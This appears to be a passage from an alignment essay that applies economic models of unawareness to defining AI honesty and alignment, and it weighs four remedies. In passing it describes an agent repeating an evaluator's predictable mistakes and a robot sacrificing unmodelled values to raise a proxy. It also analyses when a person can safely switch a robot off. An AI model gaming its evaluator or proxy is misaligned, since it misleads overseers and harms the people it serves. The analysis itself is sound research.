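A projection is a translation map that the modeller supplies. Suppose the richer set contains the three wind bands and the poorer one contains only "storm" and "no storm". The middle band could map to either, but the lattice includes just one projection between the two sets, so the modeller has already chosen the threshold.

Often neither party has the richer vocabulary. The weather system may model wind but not thunder, while the person recognizes storms by thunder and has no concept of wind speed. A lattice must then contain another set above both of theirs, with states that specify wind and thunder together. *Preference-Based Unawareness* says that the highest set may be interpreted as the "objective" one. An economist can write down that set for an invented example, but the developers of an AI with unfamiliar concepts can't, because they would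 need to know the AI's vocabulary as well as their own.

Some models use a single set of states, but that set still has to express everything that any of the agents can think about. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that the 1998 theorem doesn't rule out ordinary models and that these can represent two of three notions of awareness. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, uses a set of partial states and a rule that determines which events each agent is aware of.

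Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's 2013 theory comes closer to doing without a richer set of states. It concerns one person whose awareness grows, and nobody needs to know the larger set in advance. Under their rule, reverse Bayesianism, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same. Suppose a doctor in 1940 thinks that plan B leaves a patient healthy with probability 0.75 and without a heartbeat with probability 0.25. If she then learns of the ventilated state and gives it 0.6, the others fall to 0.3 and 0.1, which keeps their ratio at three to one. The rule carries her probabilities into the larger model, but it doesn't determine the new state's value to her.

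Economists have also studied contracts in which one party is unaware of some possibilities. In these models, the party offering the contract typically knows of more possibilities and chooses which ones to mention. When the agent is a capable AI, the principal may be the unaware party.

### Four ways to repair the definition

The most direct remedy is to fix one translation map and define honesty and alignment relative to it. De Blanc's procedure selects a map automatically, while Kosoy's proposal includes one in every hypothesis. If the developers set the threshold for a storm at 50 km/h, the system's honest answer is "yes", and theorems about honesty apply again. But the map may be arbitrary in exactly the cases that matter. Developers who chose 75 would train the system to give the opposite answer, and no observation of the wind would show that either group was wrong. Natural latents could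 reduce this arbitrariness, but only for concepts that meet their conditions.

A more cautious repair extends Field's account of words with two partial referents by requiring a good result under every admissible map. If every threshold from 50 to 75 is admissible, neither "yes" nor "no" is definitely honest in the example. "Yes" would be definitely honest if the probability of winds above 75 rose to 0.7. The rule's classifications are hard to dispute, but it may leave most answers unclassified.

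Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a related result about a person who wants protection against every way in which a robot might raise its proxy. In the worst case, the robot gives up a huge amount of an attribute that the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, so her only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, which gains her nothing. They get a better outcome by assuming that the robot doesn't waste resources. An agent that has to satisfy many translation maps needs a similar restriction on which maps count, and someone has to justify it.

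Demski proposes judging the agent by the principal's own model, which already contains the variables she cares about. In a causal influence diagram, this comes close to rewarding the agent for agreeing with her. Friedl and colleagues note that a fuller treatment would give the evaluator her own model and use her best guess from it. If the agent could predict the mistakes in that model, its best policy would be to repeat them. Using the beliefs she would endorse on reflection, as Demski suggests, should remove many of these mistakes, but developers can't observe those beliefs.

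The remaining option is to define alignment by whether an agent defers to people and accepts correction, instead of by outcomes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a version in which the person inspects the world at regular intervals and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. At each step, she should choose the attributes that add the most utility for the resources they use. In the content example, an extra unit of resources at the start adds about 0.5 to utility if it goes to revenue or engagement quality, and about 0.07 if it goes to diversity or well-being, so she should begin with the original proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, the gain per unit is 0.1 for each, and she should switch the robot off because true utility is at its maximum of 20.

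This guarantee holds only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, and doesn't interfere with her ability to correct it. She must also be able to see how much diversity and well-being remain, which she can in the model because the state is a list of her own attributes. If the state were given to her in the robot's variables, she might not know when to stop the robot, and it would continue even if it were perfectly obedient.

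Deference also needs translation, because "the principal" and "switch off" have to refer to something in the agent's model, as Yudkowsky argued about programmers. This is probably much easier than translating everything the principal values, since most instructions come from an obvious person in an ordinary situation. But a deferential agent choosing between plan A and plan B would ask her whether the ventilated patient counts as alive, and she would have to decide.
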